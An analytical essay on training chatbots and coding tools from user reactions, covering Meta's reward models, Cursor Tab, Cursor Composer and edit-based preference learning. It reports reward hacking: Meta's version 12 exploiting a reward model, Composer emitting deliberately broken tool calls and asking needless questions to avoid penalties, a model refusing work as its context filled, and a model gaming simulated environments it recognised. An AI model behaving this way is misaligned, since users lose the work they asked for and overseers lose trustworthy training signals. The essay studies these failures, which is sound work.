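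These last two biases do less harm when a developer compares replies to the same prompt, because every candidate has the same use and conversation history, and an equal bonus for all of them doesn't change which one ranks highest. They do more harm when a reply can gain the bonus by itself, for example by turning an ordinary chat romantic, or when the developer compares scores across prompts. Meta had the second problem with its main reward model. Longer conversations got lower scores, so when the company looked for hard prompts by picking those with the lowest average score, role-play and romantic conversations appeared four times too often. It switched to picking prompts where the candidates' scores differed most.

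A chatbot can also copy habits from earlier turns, even if training doesn't reward them. Meta removed all emojis from the reward model's input, so that emojis could not raise the reward, and trained a chatbot for 120 steps. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, which Meta attributes to the chatbot copying the style of the earlier conversation. A developer who notices a bad habit after training therefore can't assume that the reward caused it.

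### A smaller role in ranking replies

Meta kept the reaction classifiers to provide additional scores for ranking candidates in rejection sampling. If the annotator-based reward model gives two candidates similar scores, a predicted thumbs-up can help decide which one becomes a training example.

The biases remain, but as with Chai's best-of-N selection, the model has less opportunity to exploit them. The other scores also still count. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new replies after each update, so a small preference for warm goodbyes can make them more common, and the next update then rewards more of them. Repeated rounds of rejection sampling can cause the same drift more slowly. Meta reports A/B tests of image generation, fresh prompts and different training losses, but none that isolates the reaction classifiers, so their contribution to the results below is unknown.

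### Version 12

Meta compared each new version with the previous one in week-long A/B tests. It measured how regularly users engaged during the week (breadth) and how much those who engaged at all did so (depth). It also recorded how often its reward models scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's. Meta trained one reward model on users' conversations and one on conversations inside the company, with annotators' preferences as the labels for both.

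| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user-traffic reward model | Win rate, internal reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

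The changes in breadth for versions 8, 12 and 15 are within the margin of error, as are the changes in depth for versions 8 and 9. Version 12's 2.9% loss of depth is barely outside its margin of 2.7 points.

The user-traffic reward model rated version 12 as the biggest improvement of any version, but the internal reward model rated the old version higher, and users engaged less deeply with the new one. If the replies had become better in general, both reward models should have rated them higher. Meta concluded that training had overfitted to the user-traffic reward model, meaning that version 12 had learned to produce replies that this model scored too highly.

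This is reward hacking. Version 12 exploited a reward that predicted paid annotators' preferences, so relying on annotators instead of users' reactions did not remove the problem. The reward models were often wrong even before a chatbot had been trained to score well on them. When Meta tested them on later batches of annotations, their predictions matched the annotators' preferences 55–60% of the time on fixed conversations and 50–55% on live ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding new annotations to the training data improved the results on those batches.

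Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. It limits the win rate because training that pushes it very high tends to produce replies unlike those the reward model learned from, and the model's scores for such replies are mostly unreliable. Before the launch, the reward model already rated new versions above old ones more often than people did. For instance, it rated version 4 above version 3 in 57.4% of comparisons, while human judges preferred version 4 in 50.2%.

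The 65% limit has little evidence behind it. Version 11 exceeded it and still increased depth by 18.2%. Meta states that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth. A second reward model, which compares two replies directly, put version 14 at 64.0%, so whether it broke the limit depends on which model is used. The gap between the two reward models may have been a better warning, since it was 27 points for version 12 and about 11 for version 14. With only one clear failure, nobody can say where to set a limit on either the score or the gap.

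### A better companion or one that is harder to leave

The ceiling guards against a chatbot that scores well with the reward model but badly with users. It doesn't protect users who respond as predicted and are worse off for it. Meta defined success as engagement, and people would come back more often and talk longer whether a chatbot became a better companion or just harder to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found that hinting at one more thing to say kept people typing after a goodbye without making them any happier to continue. Under Meta's definition, that could count as an improvement in depth.

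Depth averages only over people who engaged during the week, so it can rise because casual users have stopped coming. If a version puts off people who would have sent one message, the average goes up even if the remaining users don't change their behavior. Breadth would show some of that loss, so it helps to read the two together.

Some of the gains also came from new features. Version 9 introduced images on request. Meta credits these with 1.7% more breadth than a text-only chatbot, about as much as that version gained in total. In version 10, the chatbot began to add images without being asked, which Meta calls the main source of that version's gain. The figures for these two versions are therefore weak evidence of whether the training improved the conversation.

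Some evidence that the characters improved doesn't rest on engagement. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. A language model judged the replies, which came from chats in which staff and specialists made mild attempts to trip the characters up. Most of that progress came before the launch, and Meta credits the annotators, who had marked and rewritten such replies, so it can't count as evidence for training on users' reactions. For the later versions, Meta also tracked needless refusals, preachy replies and walls of text, but did not report asking users whether they were glad of the time they spent.

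Meta's tests also lasted only a week. Over thirty days at Chai, the reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, and Meta's shorter tests could have missed a similar difference.

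## Cursor Tab: training on accepted and rejected code suggestions

Tab, a feature of Cursor's code editor, suggests a programmer's next edit. Meta decided against using predicted reactions as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, but Cursor trains Tab using programmers' actual reactions as rewards, without a classifier to predict them.

Code completion tools like Tab show a suggestion in grey text while the programmer is working. The programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key, dismiss it, or keep typing. The tool's developer gets a reaction to each suggestion within seconds, and most are rejections. At JetBrains, another maker of code editors, programmers accept about 31% of the suggestions they see (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026, *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*). Unlike a chatbot, a completion tool can avoid rejection by showing nothing, because the programmer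 usually didn't ask for a suggestion and may not notice that one is missing.

### Copilot's filter

GitHub Copilot was already holding back suggestions in 2022. Parth Thakkar reverse-engineered its editor extension and described how it did this in *Copilot Internals* (2022). The extension calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language, whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and the last character before the cursor. An opening parenthesis raised the score and a closing one lowered it, probably because code that ends in a closing parenthesis is more often finished. If the score was below 15%, the extension didn't ask the model for a suggestion.

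Cursor describes this filter as a forerunner of its own method and guesses that the score predicted whether the user would accept a suggestion. GitHub hasn't confirmed this. GitHub (2023) said only that a small model used information such as the user's last reaction, and that it reduced unwanted suggestions by 4.5%. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) gives Cursor's guess some support. It describes a filter that does predict acceptance, and reports that GitHub added a minimal version of it to Copilot after the researchers presented their work to the company.

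### Rewarding accepted suggestions

A filter can block a bad suggestion but can't make the model write a better one. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, therefore chose to train the Tab model itself. Tab runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. To illustrate the method, they use a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average:

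0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p, the probability of acceptance, is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will show suggestions only above that threshold. Rewards of 0.9 for acceptance and −0.1 for rejection would lower the threshold to 10%. Cursor's real reward also takes into account the length of the suggestion and the chance to suggest further edits elsewhere in the code, but the company hasn't published the formula.

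Mozannar and colleagues show how a developer could derive a threshold from the programmer's time. Under some simplifying assumptions, a suggestion saves time only if its chance of acceptance is above:

p* = (time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code by hand − time to edit the accepted suggestion)

Suppose a suggestion appears instantly and takes 3 seconds to check, writing the code by hand takes 15 seconds, and editing the suggestion takes 3. The threshold is then 3/(15 − 3), or 25%. In practice, Mozannar and colleagues could hardly predict checking times from Copilot's logs, so their filter used only the chance of acceptance.

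Saving time may also be the wrong goal. In *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) had nine people type sentences with and without suggested words. A correct suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50. With delays that short, the fastest policy in their simulation was to show every suggestion, however unlikely, although earlier research had found that users don't want constant suggestions. Code takes longer to check than a single word, so the result may not apply to Tab. Still, a developer who sets a threshold for showing suggestions is also deciding how much interruption users should put up with.

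Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient, R · ∇ log π(y | x), where x is the state of the user's code and y is what Tab does (show a particular suggestion or show nothing). Under the illustrative reward, R is 0 whenever Tab shows nothing, so those cases don't change the model directly. Training makes Tab show suggestions less often by lowering the probability of those that users reject, which leaves more probability for showing nothing.

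This method needs on-policy data, meaning data from the current version of the model. If an update stops Tab from suggesting a comment after every function, the old log is still full of rejected comments and has few examples of what the new model suggests instead. Cursor therefore deploys each new version and collects users' reactions to it before the next update. Each round of deployment and collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours and would cover about 25 to 33 million requests if they were spread evenly over the day.

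Even with fresh data, Cursor can't tell whether a suggestion would have helped when Tab showed nothing. Because the model's choices are partly random, it will still make some suggestions in similar situations, but the less often it makes them, the less Cursor learns about those situations. JetBrains has a related problem. To train a new filter, de Moor and colleagues have to switch off the old one while they collect data, because otherwise the log would be biased towards suggestions the old filter let through.

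### Fewer rejections, but about as many acceptances

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, the new model would make 790 suggestions and users would accept about 303 of them. Rejections would fall from 700 to about 487.

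A perfect filter could have achieved almost the same result. If Cursor had kept the old model and hidden 21% of its suggestions, all of them ones that users would have rejected, the accept rate would have risen by 27%. But real filters also hide some suggestions that users would have accepted. The filter that Mozannar and colleagues tested on past sessions hid 25% of suggestions, and users had accepted about 5% of those. If Tab also withheld some good suggestions, the ones it still showed must have improved enough to make up for them. Cursor's two figures aren't enough to separate the effect of filtering from that of better suggestions. The company also doesn't report how it compared the models or how much code users accepted.

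Cursor intended Tab to withhold some suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain argue that sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the user will do next, and that wrong guesses are distracting. Users benefit from fewer interruptions, and they lose little when a suggestion is missing because they were going to write the code anyway. Doing nothing does more harm when a user has asked for work to be done, as with Composer, the coding agent Cursor later trained in a similar way.

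GitHub's figures for Copilot's next edit suggestions, a feature much like Tab, show a similar pattern. GitHub A/B tested each 2025 release against the version then in use. The last column below multiplies the first two changes, assuming all the changes are relative.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
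| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Only the April release clearly increased the number of accepted suggestions, even though the later two had larger gains in acceptance rate. In May, GitHub made Copilot offer suggestions less often because some users had complained about getting too many, although others wanted more. GitHub's reinforcement learning used scores from a large language model, not users' reactions. Users' reactions still influenced which model GitHub released, because it tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer before one did well enough in A/B tests to replace the May version.

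JetBrains also measured the share of users' code that came from completions. In A/B tests by de Moor and colleagues, a filter trained on accepted and rejected suggestions raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, but that share fell by 10% to 14%. Each test had only 157 to 278 users, and none of the declines was statistically significant. Still, the share fell in all three languages, and de Moor and colleagues treat this as a drawback of the filter. JetBrains' earlier *AI Code Completion* (2025) reported that a similar filter raised acceptance by about 50% and kept the share steady.

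### What acceptance measures

A higher acceptance rate is limited evidence of better code, because users' reactions also depend on what they are doing when a suggestion appears. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, 21 programmers labelled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking or checking code. A model that used only Copilot's logs predicted their reactions with 62% accuracy, and adding the labels raised this to 84%.

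*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a filter that used only the programmer's behaviour, not the code or the suggestion. The acceptance rate at one research centre rose from 18.4% to 34.2% after the filter was introduced, though this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to come from developers and projects with higher past acceptance rates. A model trained to raise acceptance can therefore do so partly by making suggestions to developers who usually accept them.

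Rewarding acceptance may also favour short suggestions. Suppose each line of a suggestion has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, and the user accepts only if every line is right. A one-line suggestion has an 80% chance of acceptance, but a five-line one has a 33% chance. Under Cursor's illustrative reward, the short suggestion earns 0.55 on average and the long one 0.08. A model could earn more by offering the five lines one at a time, although the user would have to stop and check five times.

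Mozannar and colleagues tested this idea using the logs of 535 Copilot users at Microsoft, who had seen about 169,000 suggestions in two weeks. They trained a reward model to predict acceptance from the code and the suggestion. They then took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one off at every point, and scored the resulting fragments with the reward model. Ideally, the complete solution would score highest. When the prompt already included the first line or more of the solution, the highest-scoring fragment ended in the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token, such as the word "return".

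The experiment ranked fragments and didn't train a code model, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning would produce. The reward model had also learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may have been mostly short. But GitHub later reported the same problem in its product. *The road to better completions* says the original Copilot was optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate, which GitHub realised could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Cursor's real reward counts length, which should reduce the problem, but the formula is unpublished, so we don't know by how much.

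### Code that stays in the file

GitHub now also optimises for "accepted and retained characters", the amount of suggested code that users accept and keep. It reports that a newer model scored 20% higher on this measure and had a 12% higher acceptance rate. The newer model also responded faster, so better code may not explain the whole increase.

In 2022, Copilot was already checking whether users kept its code. Thakkar found that the extension looked for each accepted suggestion after 15 and 30 seconds, and after 2, 5 and 10 minutes. It counted the suggestion as still present if the word-level changes were less than half its length. When JetBrains trains its filter, it gives an acceptance less weight the more the user later edits the suggestion.

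These measures catch some mistakes that acceptance misses. De Moor and colleagues cite research in which programmers often accepted suggestions and put off checking them. If a programmer accepts a function and deletes it a minute later, it still counts as a success in the acceptance rate, but not in a retention measure. However, retention also counts any error that stays in the file as a success, such as code that mishandles leap years, which may go unnoticed for months. GitHub therefore also runs suggestions against projects with automated tests and has a language model grade them. Cursor hasn't published results of either kind for the new Tab model.

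Counting retained characters can also encourage padding, because a comment adds characters without breaking the program and a busy programmer may not bother to delete it. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning made completions too long and filled them with comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking and responded by penalising unnecessary comments. The problem may not have come from counting retained characters, since GitHub describes rewards for quality, relevance and helpfulness.

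Nobody outside Cursor has reproduced its result with real users. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source version of the method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. The team didn't have enough users to train on, so a language model scored the completions instead. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but this isn't evidence about training on users' reactions.

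Another code editor, Zed, has tools that could help show whether a quieter model is withholding useful suggestions. According to Zed's *How we developed Zeta2*, the company looked for unexpected problems before releasing the model by running it on users' code without showing them its suggestions. Kunkle's (2026) talk *How We Built Zeta2* also describes recording the "settled state" of code, once the user has finished changing it. A developer could compare the hidden suggestions with this settled code. A suggestion that closely matched what the user wrote might have saved some typing. A poor match would be harder to interpret, because there is often more than one good way to write the code, and the user's version may contain a bug.

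## Cursor Composer: how a coding agent learned to avoid negative rewards

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code to make changes that a programmer describes. Cursor first trained it on simulated tasks, then began training it on users' reactions, as it had already done with Tab. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method and two problems with it. Composer had learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Both are *evasions*, behaviors that avoid negative reactions without improving the model's work.

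### A new version every five hours

In simulated training, Composer works on copies of software projects, and Cursor scores the result automatically. Jackson and colleagues think this simulation reproduces the computer well but not the person using it. A developer can have another model play the user, but that model will sometimes react in ways no real user would. Training on real users' interactions avoids this problem.

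Each round starts with the *checkpoint* (the saved version of the model) that users currently use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions and turns their reactions into rewards. It then updates the model and runs the new checkpoint on its test suites, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the sessions of Cursor's own engineers. If the new checkpoint is not significantly worse than the old one, Cursor deploys it and starts again.

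A round takes about five hours, so the data are on-policy or nearly on-policy. The rewards are still noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to make progress. Jackson and colleagues say that training on older data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor has not disclosed which reactions it rewards or how much each one counts. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the host asked about the reward signal. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, declined to answer, saying only that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a particular output. He also said Cursor still needs simulation because people won't use a bad agent, so the model has to be good before their reactions can improve it.

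*Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how Cursor compares versions of its harness, the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions. Cursor tracks the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code changes that are still in the user's codebase after fixed periods. It also has a language model read users' replies to judge whether they were satisfied. Heule and Katz consider a user moving on to the next feature a strong sign of success, and a user pasting in an error report a reliable sign of failure. Composer's rewards may use similar measures, but Cursor has not confirmed this.

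### Small gains in an A/B test

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5, among people using Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for them.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Users sending a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or confidence intervals, and they don't say how long the test ran or whether the changes are relative. If they are relative and 10% of users had been sending dissatisfied follow-ups, the new share would be 9.7%, or about three fewer users per thousand. Chance would often produce a gap of that size with 10,000 users in each group, but almost never with a million. Cursor has enough users to detect such small effects, so the gains may well be real.

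It is harder to tell what caused these improvements. Suppose Composer makes 1,000 edits and 800 of them persist. It then learns to ask a question instead of making 30 of its riskiest edits, of which only 6 would have persisted. Now 794 of the remaining 970 edits persist, which raises the rate from 80% to 81.9%. That relative gain of 2.3% is about what Cursor measured, even though no edit has improved. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many edits each version made, or whether the test ran before or after they stopped Composer from avoiding edits.

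Lower latency is a clear benefit if Composer did the same work faster. But writing a question takes less time than changing several files, so latency may have fallen because Composer asked more questions and made fewer edits.

Later versions of Composer improved much more on Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, where the score rose from 44.2% for Composer 1.5 to 61.3% for Composer 2 (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). The report attributes Composer 2's performance to further training on code and large-scale reinforcement learning in simulation, so the improvement is not evidence that training on users' reactions helps.

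### Broken tool calls

An agent acts through *tool calls*, messages in a fixed format that tell the software running the model to do something, such as read a file or run a command. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist or leaves out a required detail, the call is invalid and nothing happens. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer then learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as negative.

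A policy gradient can teach a model to make broken calls without any plan on the model's part, though Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" this trick and broke the calls deliberately. Cursor has not published its loss, so the following example does not use it, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose that on a hard task the model makes a valid attempt with probability 0.95 and emits a broken call with probability 0.05. A valid attempt earns +1 20% of the time and −1 the other 80%, for an average of −0.6. The model computes the probabilities of its two actions from raw scores called *logits*, and raising the logit of the broken call makes broken calls more likely.

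When the model samples a broken call, the policy gradient changes that logit in proportion to the reward times 0.95. When it samples a valid attempt, the change is proportional to the reward times −0.05, because anything that makes valid attempts more likely makes broken calls less likely. If the developer discards broken calls, only the valid attempts count, and the average change is:

0.95 × (−0.6) × (−0.05) = +0.0285

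Broken calls become more likely even though training never rewards one. The valid attempts mostly fail, so training makes them less likely, and the probability they lose has to go somewhere. If the developer instead keeps the broken calls and scores them at −1, they add a term of their own:

0.0285 + 0.05 × (−1) × 0.95 = −0.019

Now broken calls become less likely. More generally, if b is the probability of a broken call, the average change is:

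b × (1 − b) × (reward for a broken call − average reward for a valid attempt)

Discarding a broken call has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0, which is better than the −0.6 average for valid attempts on the hard task. On an easy task where valid attempts average +0.6, a reward of 0 is worse than average, and the same formula gives −0.0285. A model that can tell hard tasks from easy ones would therefore learn to break calls only on the hard ones, which matches what Cursor saw. The effect grows as broken calls become more common. Once they make up half of the model's responses to the hard task, the change is +0.15, about five times its initial value.

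Developers often subtract a *baseline* from each reward, so that training reinforces attempts that did better than usual and discourages those that did worse. If the baseline is the average reward of the retained attempts at the same task, here −0.6, their rewards average 0 after the subtraction. Training then no longer favours the discarded calls, though they still go unpunished.

Cursor can compute such a baseline in simulation, where Composer 2 makes several attempts at each task. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that runs the model during this training, gives 16 and 128 attempts as examples in the Sequoia Capital podcast. Each live request gets only one attempt, so there are no others to average. The developer could instead subtract the average over the whole batch, but that mixes hard tasks with easy ones. If the batch averages +0.3, valid attempts at the hard task average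 −0.9 after the subtraction, and the push towards broken calls grows from 0.0285 to about 0.043. The developer could also train a second model to predict how well an attempt at each task will go, and use the prediction as the baseline. Cursor does not say which baseline it uses for live training, if any.

Discarding attempts can also cause problems in simulation. Some developers leave out attempts that exceed the maximum length because they consider an unfinished attempt weak evidence of the model's ability. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites earlier work in which this made outputs grow too quickly. Without the penalty for exceeding the limit, training did less to discourage long outputs. In small experiments, Cursor saw no benefit from leaving out these attempts, so it keeps them when training Composer 2.

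Jackson and colleagues don't say how common the broken calls became, how Cursor discovered them, or how large the new penalty is. The size of the penalty matters because, in the example, a score of −0.5 would still be better than the −0.6 that valid attempts earn on average, so broken calls would keep spreading, only more slowly.

### Questions instead of edits

Cursor bases part of Composer's reward on the edits the model makes. Composer can get a negative reward for an edit that the user later undoes, but not for code it never wrote, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request.

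Some of these questions may have been good ones, since Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous and not to edit too eagerly. But they believe an unspecified quirk in the reward function meant that "the incentive never reverses". At some point, asking another question should lower the model's reward overall, and it never did. They say the editing rate drops steeply if nothing is done. They noticed the problem while monitoring that rate and changed the reward function to keep it stable.

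In the example rewards Cursor used to illustrate Tab's training, Tab also gets 0 for showing nothing. This works for Tab because a missing suggestion is only a small inconvenience to the programmer. But someone who gives Composer a task is waiting for the result, and a question hands part of the work back to them, so a reward of 0 is too high for a question that Composer didn't need to ask.

Some invented numbers show how the incentive might fail to reverse. Suppose an edit earns +1 if it persists and −1 if the user undoes it, so an edit with probability p of persisting earns 2p − 1 on average. Composer can also ask a question before editing, without a penalty. For a fairly clear request, the answer might raise p from 60% to 65%, which raises the average reward from 0.2 to 0.3. The model will ask, even though the user has to stop and reply for an improvement of five percentage points. It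 will ask a second question too if the answer would raise p at all.

With a penalty of 0.15 per question, asking about the clear request no longer increases the expected reward, but asking about an ambiguous one still does. If the answer raises p from 30% to 80%, the expected reward rises from −0.4 to 0.6, a net gain of 0.85 after the penalty. Setting the penalty too high creates the opposite problem, where the agent guesses what the user meant and rewrites files based on that guess.

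Cursor tests for both problems. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes one evaluation with ambiguous requests and another with questions that Composer should answer without editing any code. The report's main results don't include scores for either evaluation, so outsiders can't tell what balance Cursor reached between the two problems.

A stable editing rate doesn't show that Composer asks the right questions, because Composer could keep the same rate while asking about clear requests and guessing at ambiguous ones. One possible check is to have the model write its edit before it asks and again after the user replies. If the two edits are nearly identical, the question was probably unnecessary.

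The direction of the bias depends on the reward. Meta found that a classifier predicting thumbs-ups would discourage clarifying questions, while Composer's reward encouraged them. Agents may also put off work for reasons unrelated to users' reactions. Heule and Katz describe an unnamed model that began refusing work as its context window (the amount of text it can take into account) filled up, on the grounds that the task seemed too big. Cursor reduced the refusals by changing the prompt.

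### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step between the user's reaction and the reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object if it doesn't work. Each attempt at cheating then serves as a bug report of a flaw in the training. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

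That last claim is true, but it applies only if its condition is met. Users who got a broken call instead of a solution had good reason to complain, but their complaints couldn't discourage broken calls because Cursor was discarding those examples. Users who got needless questions may have been annoyed too, but the reward didn't include the time they lost. Composer learned both habits even though its users may have been as unforgiving as Cursor says.

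According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor caught the needless questions through its own monitoring. The questions were easy to find because anyone with access to the logs can count edits. Broken tool calls are just as easy to count. Heule and Katz report that Cursor sorts failed calls by cause and sends an alert when a tool fails much more often than usual with a particular model. These cases are good evidence that a company can catch an evasion that leaves a visible trace if someone is looking for it.

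Errors that users miss don't show up in their reactions. Suppose Composer writes the code for a shop's discounts, and the code miscalculates refunds. The programmer tries a purchase, which works, and then asks for a login page. The code stays in the project, so it raises the Keep Rate, and a language model reading the next request would probably conclude that the programmer was satisfied. If Composer had mentioned that it hadn't tested refunds, the programmer might have checked them and sent the code back. If such warnings lead users to reject code often enough, training on these reactions will make the warnings rarer. Cursor hasn't reported this behaviour in Composer, but it also hasn't published an estimate of how many errors users miss.

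Cursor also has more ways to catch a cheating model in simulated training than its argument suggests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes tasks in which Cursor removed a feature from a project and the model had to rebuild it. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file from a Python type checker and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor discovered both with agent-based monitoring tools. While training Composer 2, it also noticed that the model had started leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal. Cursor found these behaviors by checking more than the score, which would not have revealed them.

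Cassano offers a better reason to prefer live training. He says the model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment, and then tries tricks it has learned for getting a higher reward there. Live use has no simulated environment to recognise. But he gives no figures, and the broken calls show that a model can learn tricks from live use too.

Live users and automatic tests also catch different mistakes. Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, explains that live experiments catch output that looks correct to an automatic grader but feels worse to a developer. Conversely, the refund error looks fine to the developer but would fail a proper test. Cursor guards against such errors by running every checkpoint on CursorBench before deploying it.

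That safeguard has limits. According to Jain, Cursor builds the benchmark by tracing code that its engineers committed back to the request that produced it, and uses that code as the reference solution. If the engineers overlooked an error, the reference contains it too. The safeguard could also miss a slow decline, because Cursor checks whether each checkpoint is significantly worse than the one before. At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could produce 33 in a week. If each scored a tenth of a point lower than the last, no single drop would look alarming, but the total loss would be 3.3 points. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version would reveal the decline, and Cursor may already do this.

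### Longer tasks

Users usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours, so users will respond less often but will judge finished work, which they think will make the feedback "crisper". Cassano expects Cursor will eventually have to lengthen the training cycle, although the company is trying to shorten it for now.

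Feedback on a finished task may tell Cursor more clearly whether the program runs, but users also have more code to check. The reference solution to a typical CursorBench task already changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. If users read longer changes less carefully, they will miss more errors, and the rewards will become less reliable even if the agent makes no more mistakes per line.

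Longer tasks also make it harder to tell which action deserves credit or blame. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush describe teaching Composer to summarise its own progress, so that training can cover tasks with hundreds of actions, which don't fit in its context window. In Composer 2's simulated training, every action and summary in a task gets the final reward. An invalid tool call in a session that ends well therefore gets the same credit as the actions that solved the problem.

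For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a method that corrects individual mistakes. For example, the model might call a tool that doesn't exist, then recover and finish the task. Cursor inserts a reminder listing the available tools just before the mistake and, for that turn only, trains the model to respond as it would have with the reminder. Kleine Buening and colleagues similarly used complaints from users as hints, but Cursor writes the hints itself.

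This method could discourage broken calls even in sessions that end well. It also requires Cursor to know what the mistake was, so it can't correct an error that neither the user nor the company has noticed. Cursor says it used the method in training Composer 2.5 but does not say whether it also uses the method in the live loop.

Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, trained on their staff's reactions. An agent trained this way could learn a team's conventions, but it would also learn how closely the team checks the code. If the team rarely reads the code it accepts, careless work would draw few complaints, and training would do little to correct it.

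Cursor now develops models with SpaceX, which completed its purchase of the company in August 2026. Cursor (2026) presents Grok 4.6 as an early result of this work, but doesn't mention whether users' reactions helped train it.

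## User edits and written corrections as training targets

Unlike a stop, a user's edit or a message such as "shorter, and drop the jokes" shows what the user wanted, so a developer can train the model towards it. By tracking how many of Composer's edits persist in the codebase, Cursor learns which code programmers removed, but it would learn more from the code they wrote in its place.

### One edited email, three uses

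Suppose a user's notes give Tuesday as the new day for a meeting, and an assistant drafts this email:

> Hi Sam, the meeting has moved to Thursday at 3. Please let me know if you have any questions or concerns.

The user changes it and sends this:

> Hi Sam, the meeting has moved to Tuesday at 3.

A developer can train the model to imitate the edited email. Training lowers the loss −log π(y′ | x), where x is the notes and y′ is the edited email, so the model becomes more likely to write that email from those notes. This assumes that the edited email is good.

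The developer can also use the two emails as a preference pair for direct preference optimisation, with the edited one marked as better. This assumes only that the user improved the draft, so it can work even if the edited email is still mediocre. But the pair doesn't show whether the user cared more about the day or the closing sentence.

The third option is to turn the edit into a penalty. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Counted in words, this edit has one replacement and eleven deletions, for a distance of 12. The developer can train the model to keep this distance low, assuming that a draft is worse the more editing it needs. That assumption fails here because the wrong day, which would have made Sam miss the meeting, adds only 1 to the penalty, while the harmless closing sentence adds 11.

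### CIPHER: inferring preferences without retraining

An early method used edits without changing the model. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed a framework called PRELUDE, in which an assistant infers the user's preferences from past edits and adds a description of them to its prompt. They argue that retraining a model for every user would be expensive and could make earlier safety test results unreliable. Users can also read the description and correct it.

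CIPHER, their method for doing this, first finds the past tasks most similar to the new one. A language model merges the preferences inferred from those tasks into one description, and the assistant writes its draft with that description in the prompt. If the user then makes more than minor edits, the language model writes a new description that explains them. Otherwise CIPHER assumes the description it used was right and stores it. If the description was wrong but the user was too tired to edit the draft, CIPHER would therefore store the wrong description.

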